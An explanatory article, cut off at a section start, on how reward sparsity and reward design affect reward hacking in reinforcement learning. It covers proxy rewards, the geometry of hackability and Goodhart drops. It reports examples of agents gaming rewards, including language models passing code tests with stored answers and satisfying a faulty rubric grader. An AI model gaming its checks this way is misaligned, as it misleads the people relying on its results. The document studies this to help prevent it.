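# How reward sparsity and reward design affect the exploitation of proxy rewards in reinforcement learning

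## Proxy rewards, true rewards, and what sparse and dense mean

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. The designer chooses the reward to represent a task, but the match is usually imperfect, so a program can learn to collect a lot of reward while doing the task badly.

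*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes a program trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people who play it try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the score increases when the boat hits targets along the route, not as it progresses round the course. The researchers had assumed that a program trained on the score would learn to race. Instead, it found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to arrive as they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

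The learning program is the *agent*, and everything it interacts with is its *environment*. At each step the environment is in some *state* (where the boat is, how fast it is moving, which targets are standing) and the agent picks an *action*, such as steering left. Its *policy* gives the probability of each action in every state. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their standard textbook, formalize this setup as a *Markov decision process*, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities for the next state and reward that follow each action in each state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain any information about the past that affects what happens next. In the lagoon, that includes how long ago each target fell. The reward function can depend on the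 state, the action and the next state, so its general form is R(s,a,s').

The agent does not try to maximise its next reward. It maximises the *discounted return*, the sum

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ below 1, a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − γ). Some invented numbers show how circling can beat racing. Let γ be 0.99. A boat that finishes the course in 60 steps, picking up 1.5 points a step on the way, has a return of about 68. A boat that circles for ever at only 1 point a step has a return of 100.

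### The reward the designer wants and the reward the agent gets

The *true reward* is the reward function that expresses what the designer wants. The *proxy reward* is the one the agent trains on. In CoastRunners, the proxy was the score. The true reward was something like finishing early, which the researchers had in mind but never coded. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that scores well on the proxy reward and badly on the true reward. An imperfect proxy does not always lead to reward hacking, and OpenAI noted that easily measured proxies often work well.

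Whether a proxy fails depends partly on how hard the agent pursues it. Goodhart's law is the general form of this idea, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain how this happens in training. Early on, behaviour that earns a high proxy reward tends to be good behaviour. Further training then moves the policy towards unusual behaviour that the proxy's designers had little occasion to check, and which can earn a high proxy reward without being good. The boat probably went through something similar. An agent that can barely steer will hit more targets mostly by getting further along the course, so its score and progress rise together until it can hold a tight circle.

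*Optimisation pressure* is how far training pushes the policy towards the proxy's optimum. Longer training and better algorithms both increase it. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out in *Specification gaming* that, when a specification is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one misses, so the poorer one ends up closer to what the designer meant. A *Goodhart drop* occurs when the true reward first rises and then falls as optimisation continues.

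The proxy can also become a less accurate measure of the true reward without the true reward falling. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) followed language models as they were trained on medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o-mini graded each answer against a list of criteria, and a panel of stronger judges checked the grading. Over training, the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. The panel's own scores improved slightly and then levelled off, so there was no Goodhart drop, but the models were increasingly learning to satisfy a mistaken grader.

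### Counting zeros

A *sparse* reward is zero, or uninformative, at almost every step. A *dense* reward differs from step to step, giving frequent feedback. These are working definitions, and the literature has stricter ones. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, defines sparse reward as R(s,a) = 0 for almost all states and actions. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, define *reward density* as the share of possible transitions between states whose reward exceeds some base reward, usually zero. They call rewards sparse when this share is above zero but far below one. They set no threshold, so their definition can be used to compare the sparsity of two problems but not to decide whether either is sparse.

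The words "or uninformative" are there because zeros are partly a matter of bookkeeping. Sutton and Barto give the example of a cart that has to keep a pole balanced upright. The designer can pay +1 for every step on which the pole has not fallen, or can pay nothing at all except −1 when it falls and discount the future. Either way the agent does best by keeping the pole up as long as possible. The first reward has hardly any zeros and the second has almost nothing else, yet both give the agent the same news, none until the pole drops. (Molinghen and Lenaerts's count would miss the second reward entirely, since a penalty never exceeds the base.)

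Density is also an unreliable guide to how hard a problem is. Molinghen and Lenaerts built a small maze with 101 transitions, three of which led to the goal and gave a reward. They then disabled up to four of the unrewarded transitions. This raised the density, the share of transitions that give a reward, from about 2.97 to 3.09 percent, but an agent moving at random reached the goal less often. The change in density is small, so this is a counterexample and not evidence of a trend, but it shows that the position of the rewards can matter more than their number.

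### Four things called sparse

At least four different properties go by the name, and a reward can have any one of them without the other three.

In the most literal sense, a reward function is sparse if most of its entries are zero. A fruit-picking robot might work in an orchard of a thousand trees, ten of which bear fruit, with a reward equal to the weight of each fruit it picks. The reward is zero at 99 percent of the trees. But if the robot starts every morning under the ten that bear fruit, it has no need to visit the others. It gets its first reward almost at once, receives each reward at the moment of picking, and gets more for heavier fruit.

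A reward function can be positive almost everywhere and still rarely reward the agent in practice. For example, an environment might have a thousand rooms, each with a dial that has a million settings. The agent starts in the first room, where only one setting gives a reward and opens the door, and the rest do nothing. In every other room, every setting gives an immediate reward, though some rewards are larger than others. About 99.9 percent of the entries in this reward function are above zero, but an untrained agent could turn the first dial for a very long time without receiving any reward.

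Sparsity in this sense depends on both the agent and the task. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes training video-generating models to solve puzzles, including mazes and a harder puzzle called FlowFree. Both puzzles gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. On mazes, the success rate rose from 66.1 to 72.9 percent after 1,000 training steps. On FlowFree, it went from 2.4 to 2.5 percent. The algorithm learns by comparing several attempts with one another, so it has little to compare when nearly all of them fail.

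A reward can also be called sparse because it arrives late. Suppose an agent sets the temperature in a brewery every hour and receives an hourly score for the taste of the beer being bottled, which depends on the temperatures of three weeks before. The agent gets a reward every hour, and the scores vary, but it has to work out which of some five hundred earlier decisions deserves the credit. Molinghen and Lenaerts tested delay separately from density in a grid game where agents have to block laser beams to let one another pass. They added a reward for the first time each agent crossed each beam and delayed it by zero to four steps. By their measure, the density stayed the same. Averaged over 30 runs, the agents learned better policies the shorter the delay was.

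In real tasks, a delayed reward also tends to be zero on most steps. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) uses a memory task in which the agent sees ten symbols and has to reproduce them in reverse order. One version gives a fraction of a point for each correct symbol, and the other gives the same total at the end. The second reward is both later and zero on most steps, so comparing the two versions cannot show which of these properties makes a difference.

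Finally, people call a reward sparse when it is pass-or-fail and ignores degrees of success. For example, a heating controller might earn 1 for every minute a room is at 18 degrees or warmer, and 0 for every other minute. If the room is warm about half the time, this reward is neither rare nor mostly zero, and it arrives without delay. But a room at 17.9 degrees earns the same as a freezing one, which makes learning harder. A room at 18 degrees also earns the same as one at 35, so an agent could run the heating at full power all day without losing any reward.

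None of the four properties measures whether the rewards are related to the task, which can determine whether a denser reward helps or hurts. Malegaonkar and colleagues tested this too, on a grid with an invisible path that the agent must find by probing and then remember, because a wrong step sends it back. With a reward for success alone, RetNet, one of their memory architectures, succeeded 16 percent of the time. When they also rewarded forward progress along the path, success rose to 75 percent. When they instead added small rewards, matched in frequency, for stepping back onto tiles the agent already knew, success fell to 7 percent, even though these rewards were too small to make collecting them the best policy.

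### A sparse goal and a sparse stand-in

In chess, the natural reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. This reward is sparse in several of the senses above. It is also the true reward, because the designer wants the agent to win and the reward leaves nothing out, so any difficulty is in learning from it.

Researchers usually give up a sparse true reward because it is hard to learn from. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) describes an example from fighting games, where the reward was +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Standard algorithms could not learn to play well from this, so the researchers trained on a denser reward made up of damage inflicted, damage received and a bonus for winning. They chose it so that a policy with a higher win rate would also score higher on the new reward. The change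 does no harm if they weighted the terms correctly, but otherwise it replaces a sparse true reward with a dense proxy.

A language model that writes software might earn 1 if its program passes a set of automatic tests and 0 if it does not. This reward is sparse, much as in chess. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe zero reward for every intermediate step and a single reward at the end as the typical arrangement for language models. The designer wants software that also works on inputs no test covers and that another programmer can read and repair, but a program can pass the tests by looking up stored answers for the tested inputs. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists exploiting the visible tests and neglecting unmeasured qualities as forms of reward hacking. The test reward is therefore a sparse proxy for a much broader goal, and conclusions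 about sparse rewards drawn from chess may not hold for it.

### Two opposed expectations

Sutton and Barto's advice on designing rewards is an early source for the view that sparse rewards are safer. They write that a chess program should be rewarded for winning, not for subgoals such as taking pieces or controlling the centre of the board, because it might find a way to take pieces even when doing so loses the game. The reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". Knowledge about how to play belongs elsewhere, for example in the agent's initial policy.

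Each intermediate reward is one more thing the designer can get wrong, so rewarding fewer events leaves less to exploit. CoastRunners seems to fit this pattern. If the game had rewarded only crossing the finish line, the agent would have gained nothing by staying in the lagoon.

Some evidence also suggests that people are bad at writing denser rewards. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 experts to design a reward for a simple grid world in which an agent has to keep itself fed and can eat only when it is not thirsty. 53 percent of them produced a reward whose optimal policy departed significantly from the task. The experts tended to score each situation by how good it looked, while the algorithm adds the scores up over time. This supports the advice, but the sparse alternative in the study was correct by construction, so the study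 cannot show how sparse proxies fare. Practitioners seldom follow the advice in any case. Booth and colleagues point out that Sutton and Barto themselves depart from it in their book, where they add an exploration bonus to one agent's reward.

The opposite expectation is that a sparse reward carries too little information about what the designer wants. Sutton and Barto give a simple example in a maze exercise. A robot earns +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and after a while it stops getting better at escaping. This is probably because every policy that eventually escapes earns exactly 1, however long it takes. The designer wanted a quick escape, but the reward doesn't depend on speed. A denser reward, with a penalty of −1 for each step, would favor faster escapes.

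Wang and colleagues make the same complaint about language models. An automatic check of a final answer ignores the steps that led to it, so a sound derivation and a lucky guess with invented reasoning can earn the same reward. People often assume that such checks are robust against hacking because they are objective. Describing an outcome completely is difficult even when it is physical and easy to see. Krakovna and colleagues recount a block-stacking task that rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face, as a sign that the block was on top of the blue one, and the agent flipped the red block over. If hacking comes from incomplete descriptions like these, more frequent and more detailed rewards should leave less room for it, and *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes that as the usual belief about dense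 rewards.

The two expectations concern different properties, which may be why both sound right. One is about how many points in a task give a reward, and the other is about how many different behaviours earn the same reward. The software tests give a reward only once, at the end, and they give the same reward to a careful program and a table of stored answers.

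## When a proxy reward can be exploited

An agent may visit some states thousands of times and others never. To compare a proxy reward with a true reward, it helps to separate the agent's behavior from the value each reward function assigns to that behavior.

### Policies as points and rewards as directions

The *occupancy measure* of a policy describes what the agent does. For every state s and action a, it gives the discounted frequency with which the policy takes that action in that state:

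η(s,a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

In a simplified version of the CoastRunners example, with the same invented numbers and γ = 0.99, the boat can only race, circle in the lagoon, or sit idle after finishing. A boat that circles forever has an occupancy of 100 for circling and 0 for the rest. A boat that races for 60 steps and then sits idle has an occupancy of about 45.3 for racing and 54.7 for idling. The occupancies add up to 100 in both cases because the discounted steps always add up to 1/(1 − γ), so a policy can only do more of one thing by doing less of another.

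To get the return, multiply each occupancy by the reward for that activity and add up the results. At 1.5 points a step for racing and 1 for circling, this gives the same 68 and 100 as before. A reward of 1 for every step after finishing, and nothing before, would give 54.7 for the racer and 0 for the circler. The occupancies are the same in both calculations. In general the return of a policy π is

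J(π) = Σ η(s,a) R(s,a)

which is the dot product of two lists of numbers, η·R. If the reward also depends on the next state, R(s,a) stands for its average over the states that can follow.

Some lists of numbers do not belong to any policy. An agent can act in a state only as often as it arrives there, so for every state s′ the occupancies have to satisfy

Σₐ η(s′,a) = P(s₀ = s′) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) η(s,a)

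and none of them can be negative. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, build on the standard result that the lists meeting these conditions fill a *convex polytope*, a flat-sided shape like a polygon or a cut gem, though usually in many more dimensions. Its corners are the deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, and every other policy is a weighted average of corners. With |S| states and |A| actions the shape has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, so for two states and two actions it fits on a sheet of paper.

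"Average" here means averaging occupancies, not action probabilities. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) illustrates the difference with an agent that can go left or right in a hallway. Averaging the occupancies of "always left" and "always right" gives an agent that picks a direction at random once and keeps to it, whereas averaging their action probabilities gives one that picks again at every step and wanders back and forth.

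On this shape, a reward function is the direction in which the return increases fastest. Since the return is a dot product, policies with the same return lie on the same flat slice, and the slices for different returns are parallel. The best policy is the corner furthest in the reward's direction.

### What an unhackable proxy would have to be

Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

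J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

If there is no such pair, the rewards are *unhackable*, and changing the policy can never raise the proxy return while lowering the true return, though it can change one return and leave the other the same. A pair counts even if neither policy is optimal and training would never lead from π to π′. The definition is deliberately this strict because reinforcement learning often settles on suboptimal policies and sometimes improves suddenly, so it is hard to say in advance which policies an agent will never reach.

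Their introductory example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room has a true reward of 1. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable. The robot has no reason to clean the kitchen, but any change that increases the proxy reward adds at least one rewarded room and loses at most the kitchen, so the true reward never falls. A sparser proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because the robot can increase its proxy reward by cleaning the attic alone instead of the bedroom and the kitchen, which lowers the true reward from 2 to 1.

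A proxy that ignores differences in value can also be safe or unsafe. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives a reward of 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, since it rewards the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) more than the kitchen alone.

All of this assumes that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also clean a room with some probability, the proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, which looked safe before, becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. Always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the attic nine times out of ten, scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward.

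Skalse and colleagues prove that when the agent can use any stochastic policy, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is *trivial*, meaning that every policy gets the same return from it, or if both rank all policies in the same order. The shorter version in the paper's abstract, which requires one of the two rewards to be constant, omits the case of identical orderings. Without that case, an exact copy of the true reward would count as hackable. The theorem holds for any environment with finitely many states and actions, whatever its transition probabilities.

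Treating rewards as directions gives a short proof that a proxy can be exploited unless it orders all policies as the true reward does. A policy that gives every action some probability lies in the interior of the polytope, so the agent can move a little way from it in any direction. Let u and v be the unit vectors in the directions that raise the true return and the proxy return fastest, and let θ be the angle between them. If the agent moves in the direction v − u, the proxy return changes in proportion to v·(v − u) = 1 − cos θ, and the true return in proportion to u·(v − u) = cos θ − 1. The proxy return therefore rises and the true return falls unless θ is zero, in which case the two rewards order all policies identically.

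Expected return is linear in how often a policy visits each state and action, so the direction that increases it fastest is the same at every policy. A designer therefore cannot build a cautious proxy whose return follows the true return where the designer is sure of it and stays flat elsewhere. For example, suppose a piece of work can be bad, passable or excellent, with true rewards of 0, 0.4 and 1, and a pass-or-fail proxy gives 0 for bad work and 1 for anything better. This proxy never ranks a worse piece of work above a better one, but it can still give a higher return to the worse of two agents. An agent whose work is excellent 90 percent of the time and bad the rest has a true return of 0.9 and a proxy return of 0.9, while an agent whose work is always passable has a true return of 0.4 and a proxy return of 1.

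*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem without relying on the returns being linear in the occupancies. It treats the two returns as nonlinear functions of the action probabilities and compares their gradients. Wherever the gradients point in different directions, some small change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. The argument also covers agents that plan with the correct reward but a mistaken model of their environment, where the proof from linearity doesn't work.

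The theorem applies equally to a proxy that is one degree off and one that is eighty degrees off. When θ is one degree, moving along v − u lowers the true return at less than 1 percent of the fastest possible rate. An agent that simply increased the proxy return as fast as possible would instead move along v, which raises the true return at 99.98 percent of the fastest possible rate.

### Smaller sets of policies

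Excluding the stochastic policies that a trained agent would not use does not rule out exploitation. Skalse and colleagues considered keeping only policies whose return is within some margin of the best, and keeping only policies that are nearly deterministic. However narrow the margin, the remaining set still has some volume, so it contains a policy that can be changed slightly in every direction, and the same proof applies.

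When the set of policies is finite, however, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. One way to find such a proxy is to rotate the true reward gradually until it points the opposite way. This eventually reverses every ordering, but a pair of policies must tie before it can swap places. When the first pair ties, the rotated reward gives equal value to two policies that the true reward distinguishes, without having reversed any pair. This method fails on a set with volume, because even the slightest rotation reverses some pair.

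*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original statement: the occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. Along a line, the return either always rises, always falls or stays constant. For example, in an environment with one state and two buttons, three policies could press the left button never, half the time and always. Any reward that gives two of these policies the same return gives all three the same return, so it is trivial.

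A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so unhackable proxies exist for an agent limited to those policies. However, reward functions can't produce every ordering of the policies. In an example from Skalse and colleagues with two states and two actions, there are four deterministic policies and 24 ways to order them, but only 12 of these orderings can come from a reward function. The existence result also has limited practical value. Constructing a proxy by rotating the true reward requires knowing the true reward, and most learning algorithms use stochastic policies, as do language models that sample their words.

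### Hackability and harm

Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and that their definition is arguably too strict, partly because it is symmetric. A policy with a low proxy return and a high true return makes a pair of rewards hackable just as the reverse does, although training on the proxy is unlikely to find such a policy. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change and receive no reward for it, but this would not be a flaw in the dishwashing reward.

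In practice, the two kinds of error call for different treatment. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) correct a proxy by asking people to compare behaviour trained on it with behaviour from a reference policy. When a person disagrees with the proxy, one could raise the reward for the better behaviour or lower it for the worse. Their method favours lowering it because, they argue, most known cases of hacking involve rewards that are too high somewhere. They also argue that correcting a few transitions can be enough to restore good behaviour, even when the original proxy produces a very poor policy. A hackable proxy may therefore be wrong in only a few places, and it may still be hackable after a successful repair.

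The definition also counts a reversal however small the loss of true return. Skalse and colleagues suggest counting one only if true return falls by more than some amount ε. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops a similar idea for mistaken models of the environment, where both the apparent gain and the real loss must exceed ε.

A policy can perform much worse than another policy without leaving anyone worse off than before. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object that we cannot tell whether the resulting policy is beneficial, detrimental or catastrophic just from knowing that two rewards are hackable. Suppose the true return would be 2 with no agent, and training on a proxy raises it to 8 and then lowers it to 7. The proxy is hackable and the fall from 8 to 7 is a Goodhart drop, but the true return is still much higher than it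 would be with no agent.

They propose to measure harm against two reference values. The *baseline value* is the true return if nobody deploys an agent, and anything below it is detrimental. The *orthogonal value* is the true return of a sequence of states that has nothing to do with human preferences, such as states drawn at random. It stands for the loss of everything that people, or favourable circumstances, have made good about the world. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η (a number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the occupancy measure) if

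V ≤ η · (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) · (baseline value)

In their gridworld example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that achieved 6 would have lost about 23 percent of the difference between the two. An agent that achieved 9 would be beneficial, even if it fell far short of the best policy. These values are hard to obtain outside a toy problem. The formal definition of orthogonal value uses the simplest probability distribution that a programming language can express. For the video game Minecraft, their more realistic example, they argue informally that such a distribution would be disastrous for a player's city.

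Other definitions compare the agent with an existing reference policy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), start from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under such a policy, for example ordinary human driving. In their traffic simulation, the hacking agent stops the cars it controls on a motorway on-ramp and leaves them there indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do that, so the correlation was untested in that situation. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) states the resulting criterion that hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. This is closer to what people usually mean by reward hacking. But Marklund and colleagues point out that any reference policy can be chosen, so doing worse than a very good one need not be harmful, and that a single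 point of comparison cannot distinguish a slight shortfall from a disaster.

The theorem implies that a proxy's form, whether sparse or dense, cannot guarantee that it is safe under every amount and kind of optimisation unless the proxy orders policies exactly as the true reward does.

### Why the true return rises before it falls

If a proxy reward is hackable, a harmful step exists, but training won't necessarily take it. Karwowski and colleagues explain why ordinary training might take such a step, and why it tends to do so after improving at first.

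They first define the distance between two rewards. The component of a reward function perpendicular to the flat space containing the polytope does not affect the ordering of policies. Adding the same amount to every reward, for example, changes only this component and raises every policy's return equally. They therefore project each reward onto that space and measure the angle between the two projections. This *projected angle* is zero exactly when the rewards order all policies in the same way.

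They then model training as *steepest ascent*, which always moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. From the interior of the polytope, the path runs straight along the projected proxy. If the projected angle is below 90 degrees, the true return rises too. Eventually the path hits a face of the polytope, where some action's probability has reached zero. The path then turns and follows the face in a direction that still raises the proxy return. That direction can be quite different from the original one, and the true return may fall along it.

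Whether it falls depends on how the path meets the face. Let n be an arrow of length 1 pointing straight out through the face, and φ the angle between n and the projected proxy. After the turn, the true return changes in proportion to

cos θ − cos φ · (u·n)

Since u·n is at most 1, this can be negative only if θ is larger than φ. A proxy close to the true reward is therefore safer. A path that meets a face almost head-on, with φ near zero, is more dangerous because little of the proxy's direction remains after the path turns. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the proxy return gained per unit of distance never increases from one stretch of the path to the next. Later stretches run at a wider angle to the proxy, and they argue that this is why drops become more likely as optimisation pressure grows.

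A simple example has one state and three actions, A, B and C. Their proxy rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0, and their true rewards are 0.3, 1 and 0. Both rewards rank C last, but the proxy ranks A above B, while the true reward ranks B above A. The agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × proxy reward), which is a softmax. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and a higher β means more optimisation pressure. The returns below are per step.

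| β | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| 2.2 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.005 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

At first the agent mostly chooses C less often, which raises both the proxy return and the true return. Once β reaches about 2.2, the agent rarely chooses C, and the main way to raise the proxy return further is to choose A instead of B. Each percentage point of probability moved from B to A raises the proxy return by 0.002 and lowers the true return by 0.007. The true return falls towards 0.3, which is worse than choosing at random.

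The polytope in this example is a triangle with a corner for each action. Projecting the rewards means subtracting the average from each, which gives (0.4, 0.2, −0.6) for the proxy and about (−0.13, 0.57, −0.43) for the true reward. The angle between them is 54 degrees. Without the projection it would be 35, which overstates how closely the proxy matches the true reward. Steepest ascent starts in the middle of the triangle and reaches the edge where C has probability zero at a mix of 56 percent A and 44 percent B, with a true return of 0.61. It then follows the edge to A. The angle φ for that edge is 11 degrees, well below 54, and the true return falls by 0.31 while the proxy return rises by 0.09 to its maximum. The softmax policy's path bends before it reaches the edge, so its true return peaks lower, at 0.54.

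Karwowski and colleagues illustrate the same turn by training on two proxies, R1 and R2, in an environment with two states and two actions. Only R2 produces a drop. They describe R1 in the text as further from the true reward, but their tables show the opposite. Each entry of R1 is halfway between the corresponding entries of the true reward and R2, up to rounding (the first entry of R1 is 0.248, and the other two values are 0.170 and 0.325), so R2 must be further from the true reward in angle, whatever the projection. The tables also fit their explanation.

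The true return can keep rising along the new face after a turn. In the simulations, it dropped in about a fifth of cases.

It is disputed how far this explains reward hacking outside small decision problems. In the comments on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers' blog post about the work, John Wentworth objected that the mathematics misses the central problem. He argued that a proxy within ε of the true value for every outcome is not very dangerous, because optimising it loses at most 2ε of true value. In the well-known examples, the proxy is nowhere near right once behaviour changes. When the British offered a bounty for dead snakes, people began to farm snakes, and the number of dead snakes then had almost nothing to do with what the British wanted.

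One of the researchers replied that the disagreement is about how to measure the distance between rewards. The projected angle gives equal weight to all states and actions, including those that no sensible policy would visit. Two rewards can therefore look almost identical on the behaviour people have seen so far and still be far apart in angle. On this account, the snake bounty was always a distant proxy, and it seemed close only because nobody had yet started a snake farm. This makes the example consistent with the geometric account, but it also makes the angle hard to estimate, since nobody has observed the behaviour that matters.

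Another commenter doubted that training a language model looks much like steepest ascent over occupancy measures. This seems right, because a neural network uses the same parameters in every state and so cannot adjust its behaviour in one state without affecting its behaviour in others. Its path across the polytope may therefore be very different from that of steepest ascent. The polytope's corners do not change, though, so the geometry is a better guide to where strong optimisation ends up than to the path it takes.

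### What the geometry implies for sparsity

In this picture, zeros matter only through their effect on the direction of the projected reward, and almost all of them can be added or removed without changing that direction. For example, a reward for balancing a pole can be +1 for every step on which the pole stays up, or −1 when it falls. If the pole falls at step T and both rewards are zero afterwards, the first gives a return of (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) and the second gives −γᵀ. Adding 1 to the second return and then dividing by 1 − γ gives the first, so the two rewards always order policies identically. Their projected angle is therefore zero, although one is dense and the other is sparse.

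A more general way to fill in zeros uses a *potential*, a function Φ that assigns a number to each state. The designer adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. Over a whole run, each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. With discounting, these terms cancel exactly, leaving only −Φ(s₀) for the starting state s₀. The policy doesn't affect where it starts, so the addition changes every policy's return by the same amount. Karwowski and colleagues note that all rewards related in this way have the same projection. A designer can therefore turn a reward given only at the goal into one given at every step without changing how hackable it is.

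Other changes to the zeros matter a great deal. In the three-action example, rewarding only A gives a sparser proxy, (1, 0, 0). The projected angle grows from 54 to 103 degrees, and the true return falls from 0.43 to 0.3, starting at the beginning of training. The true return never rises first, so there is no Goodhart drop, but the agent ends up with the same bad policy. Rewarding only B gives (0, 0.8, 0), which has the same number of zeros, but its projected angle is 17 degrees and the agent learns to take the best action.

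The sparse reward for winning at chess has an angle of zero to the true reward, because winning is the goal. The reward for passing software tests is nearly as sparse, but code can pass the tests without being correct, so this reward is at a nonzero angle to the true reward, and its sparsity does not reduce that angle.

The geometry does not account for the difficulty of learning. Steepest ascent uses the exact return of every policy, whereas a real agent has to find rewards before it can learn from them. In the environment with a thousand rooms and a million settings on each dial, the reward may point in exactly the right direction, yet the agent may learn nothing because it never finds it. A misaligned reward that is equally hard to find would do no harm for the same reason. Sparsity can therefore limit reward hacking by slowing the agent's progress towards the policy that maximizes the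 proxy, even when it does not change which policy that is.

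## Rewards attached to states, actions or next states

The designer of a cleaning robot could reward it for sweeping or for a floor that ends up clean. A reward for sweeping is an *action reward*, R(s,a). A reward for the clean floor is a *next-state reward*, R(s′), because it depends on the state the action leads to. The designer could also use a *state reward*, R(s), which depends only on the robot's current state, or reward a whole transition, R(s,a,s′), such as a dirty floor becoming clean. All four serve roughly the same goal, but the robot can exploit them in different ways, and they can favor different behavior when the environment changes.

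### One dirty floor, four rewards

Suppose the floor is either dirty or clean, and starts dirty. At each step the robot can sweep or throw away everything on the floor, including the children's toys, and either action leaves the floor clean. It can also tip out its dustbin, which leaves the floor dirty, or wait. Each reward is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.9. The table gives the return of four policies under each reward.

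| Policy | Floor is clean, R(s) | Robot sweeps, R(s,a) | Floor ends up clean, R(s′) | Dirty floor becomes clean, R(s,a,s′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep once, then wait | 9 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Sweep at every step | 9 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Sweep and tip out the dustbin by turns | 4.7 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Throw everything away, then wait | 9 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The designer wants the first policy, and none of the rewards makes it the single best one.

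Under the action reward, a robot that never stops sweeping earns ten times as much. It would earn the same if its broom had lost its bristles, because the reward depends on the robot's actions and not on their results. Rewarding the robot only for sweeping dirty floors would stop it from sweeping clean ones, but it would then earn the most by tipping out its dustbin to have something to sweep.

The transition reward already has that problem. The score in CoastRunners, with its reappearing targets, had much the same form. One remedy is to take away 1 whenever a clean floor becomes dirty. A robot that keeps tipping out its dustbin then has a return of 1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − …, or about 0.53, which is less than the 1 it would get for sweeping once. (Potential-based shaping, which also depends on both the present state and the next one, works in a similar way.)

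Under R(s) and R(s′), the robot gains nothing by making a mess, but it can throw the toys away and earn as much as it would by sweeping. It would earn more if throwing them away were a step quicker. The block-stacking agent that flipped the red block over exploited the same kind of reward, which depended on the height of the block's bottom face and not on how it got there. A state reward can take account of how the floor became clean only if the state includes some trace of how that happened. The cleaning robot's designer could therefore include the toys in the state and reward a clean floor only when they are still in the room.

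The columns for R(s) and R(s′) differ only by a factor of 0.9, and this is no accident. The second reward is the first one collected a step earlier, so

Σ γᵗ R(sₜ₊₁) = (Σ γᵗ R(sₜ) − R(s₀)) / γ

The policy has no influence on the starting state, so state and next-state rewards rank policies in the same way, though the rankings can differ when a run stops at the goal. If the designer stops counting rewards when the robot reaches the goal, the robot collects a next-state reward for arriving but never collects a state reward for being there.

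A reward for sweeping a dirty floor and a reward for sweeping it clean are also interchangeable as long as sweeping always works. More generally, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) notes that R(s,a,s′) adds nothing to R(s,a) as long as the environment stays fixed, because a designer can replace it with its average over the possible next states, which depends only on s and a.

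### Rewards that agree only on average

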